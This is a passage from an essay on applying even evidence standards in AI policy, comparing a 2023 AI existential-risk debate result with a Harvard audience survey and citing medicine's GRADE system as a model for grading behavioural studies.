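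A more serious objection is that people apply these standards only to findings they dislike. The 2023 debate is a small example. In the discussion under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a commenter wondered whether a 3-point swing was within the margin of error, and pointed out that the voting system had failed at the end, so some people may never have voted by email. Both doubts are reasonable, and they also apply to the Harvard survey, which lost 40 of its first 129 respondents before the second poll. Anyone who dismisses the debate result has to be nearly as sceptical about how far the Harvard result generalises. The debate also had no control group, so people who cite it as a defeat for the pessimists can't dismiss the Harvard survey for lacking one.

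The government researcher who replied to the readiness levels made a similar complaint about whole disciplines, arguing that nobody asks whether medicine is suitable for policy, although medical research also has replication problems. This is only half right, because doctors do keep using medical evidence, but they built GRADE because they doubted much of it, and they routinely rate their own studies as low or very low quality. Behavioural scientists who want their evidence treated like medical evidence should welcome the same grading.

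Readers can check whether they are applying an even standard by imagining the opposite result. If the Harvard audience had lowered its estimates by 6 points, a campaigner might not have accepted 89 self-selected people as evidence that the arguments fail. In that case, the campaigner should not accept the rise as evidence that they work. A stricter method is to judge the design before reading the results, or to ask a colleague to pass on only the methods section. Committees could also extend the advance agreement that Bommasani's team recommends to the studies themselves. Staff could ask both sides of a hearing what sample, comparison group and margin of error they would accept from a study that went against them, and hold them to their answers when the study arrives.
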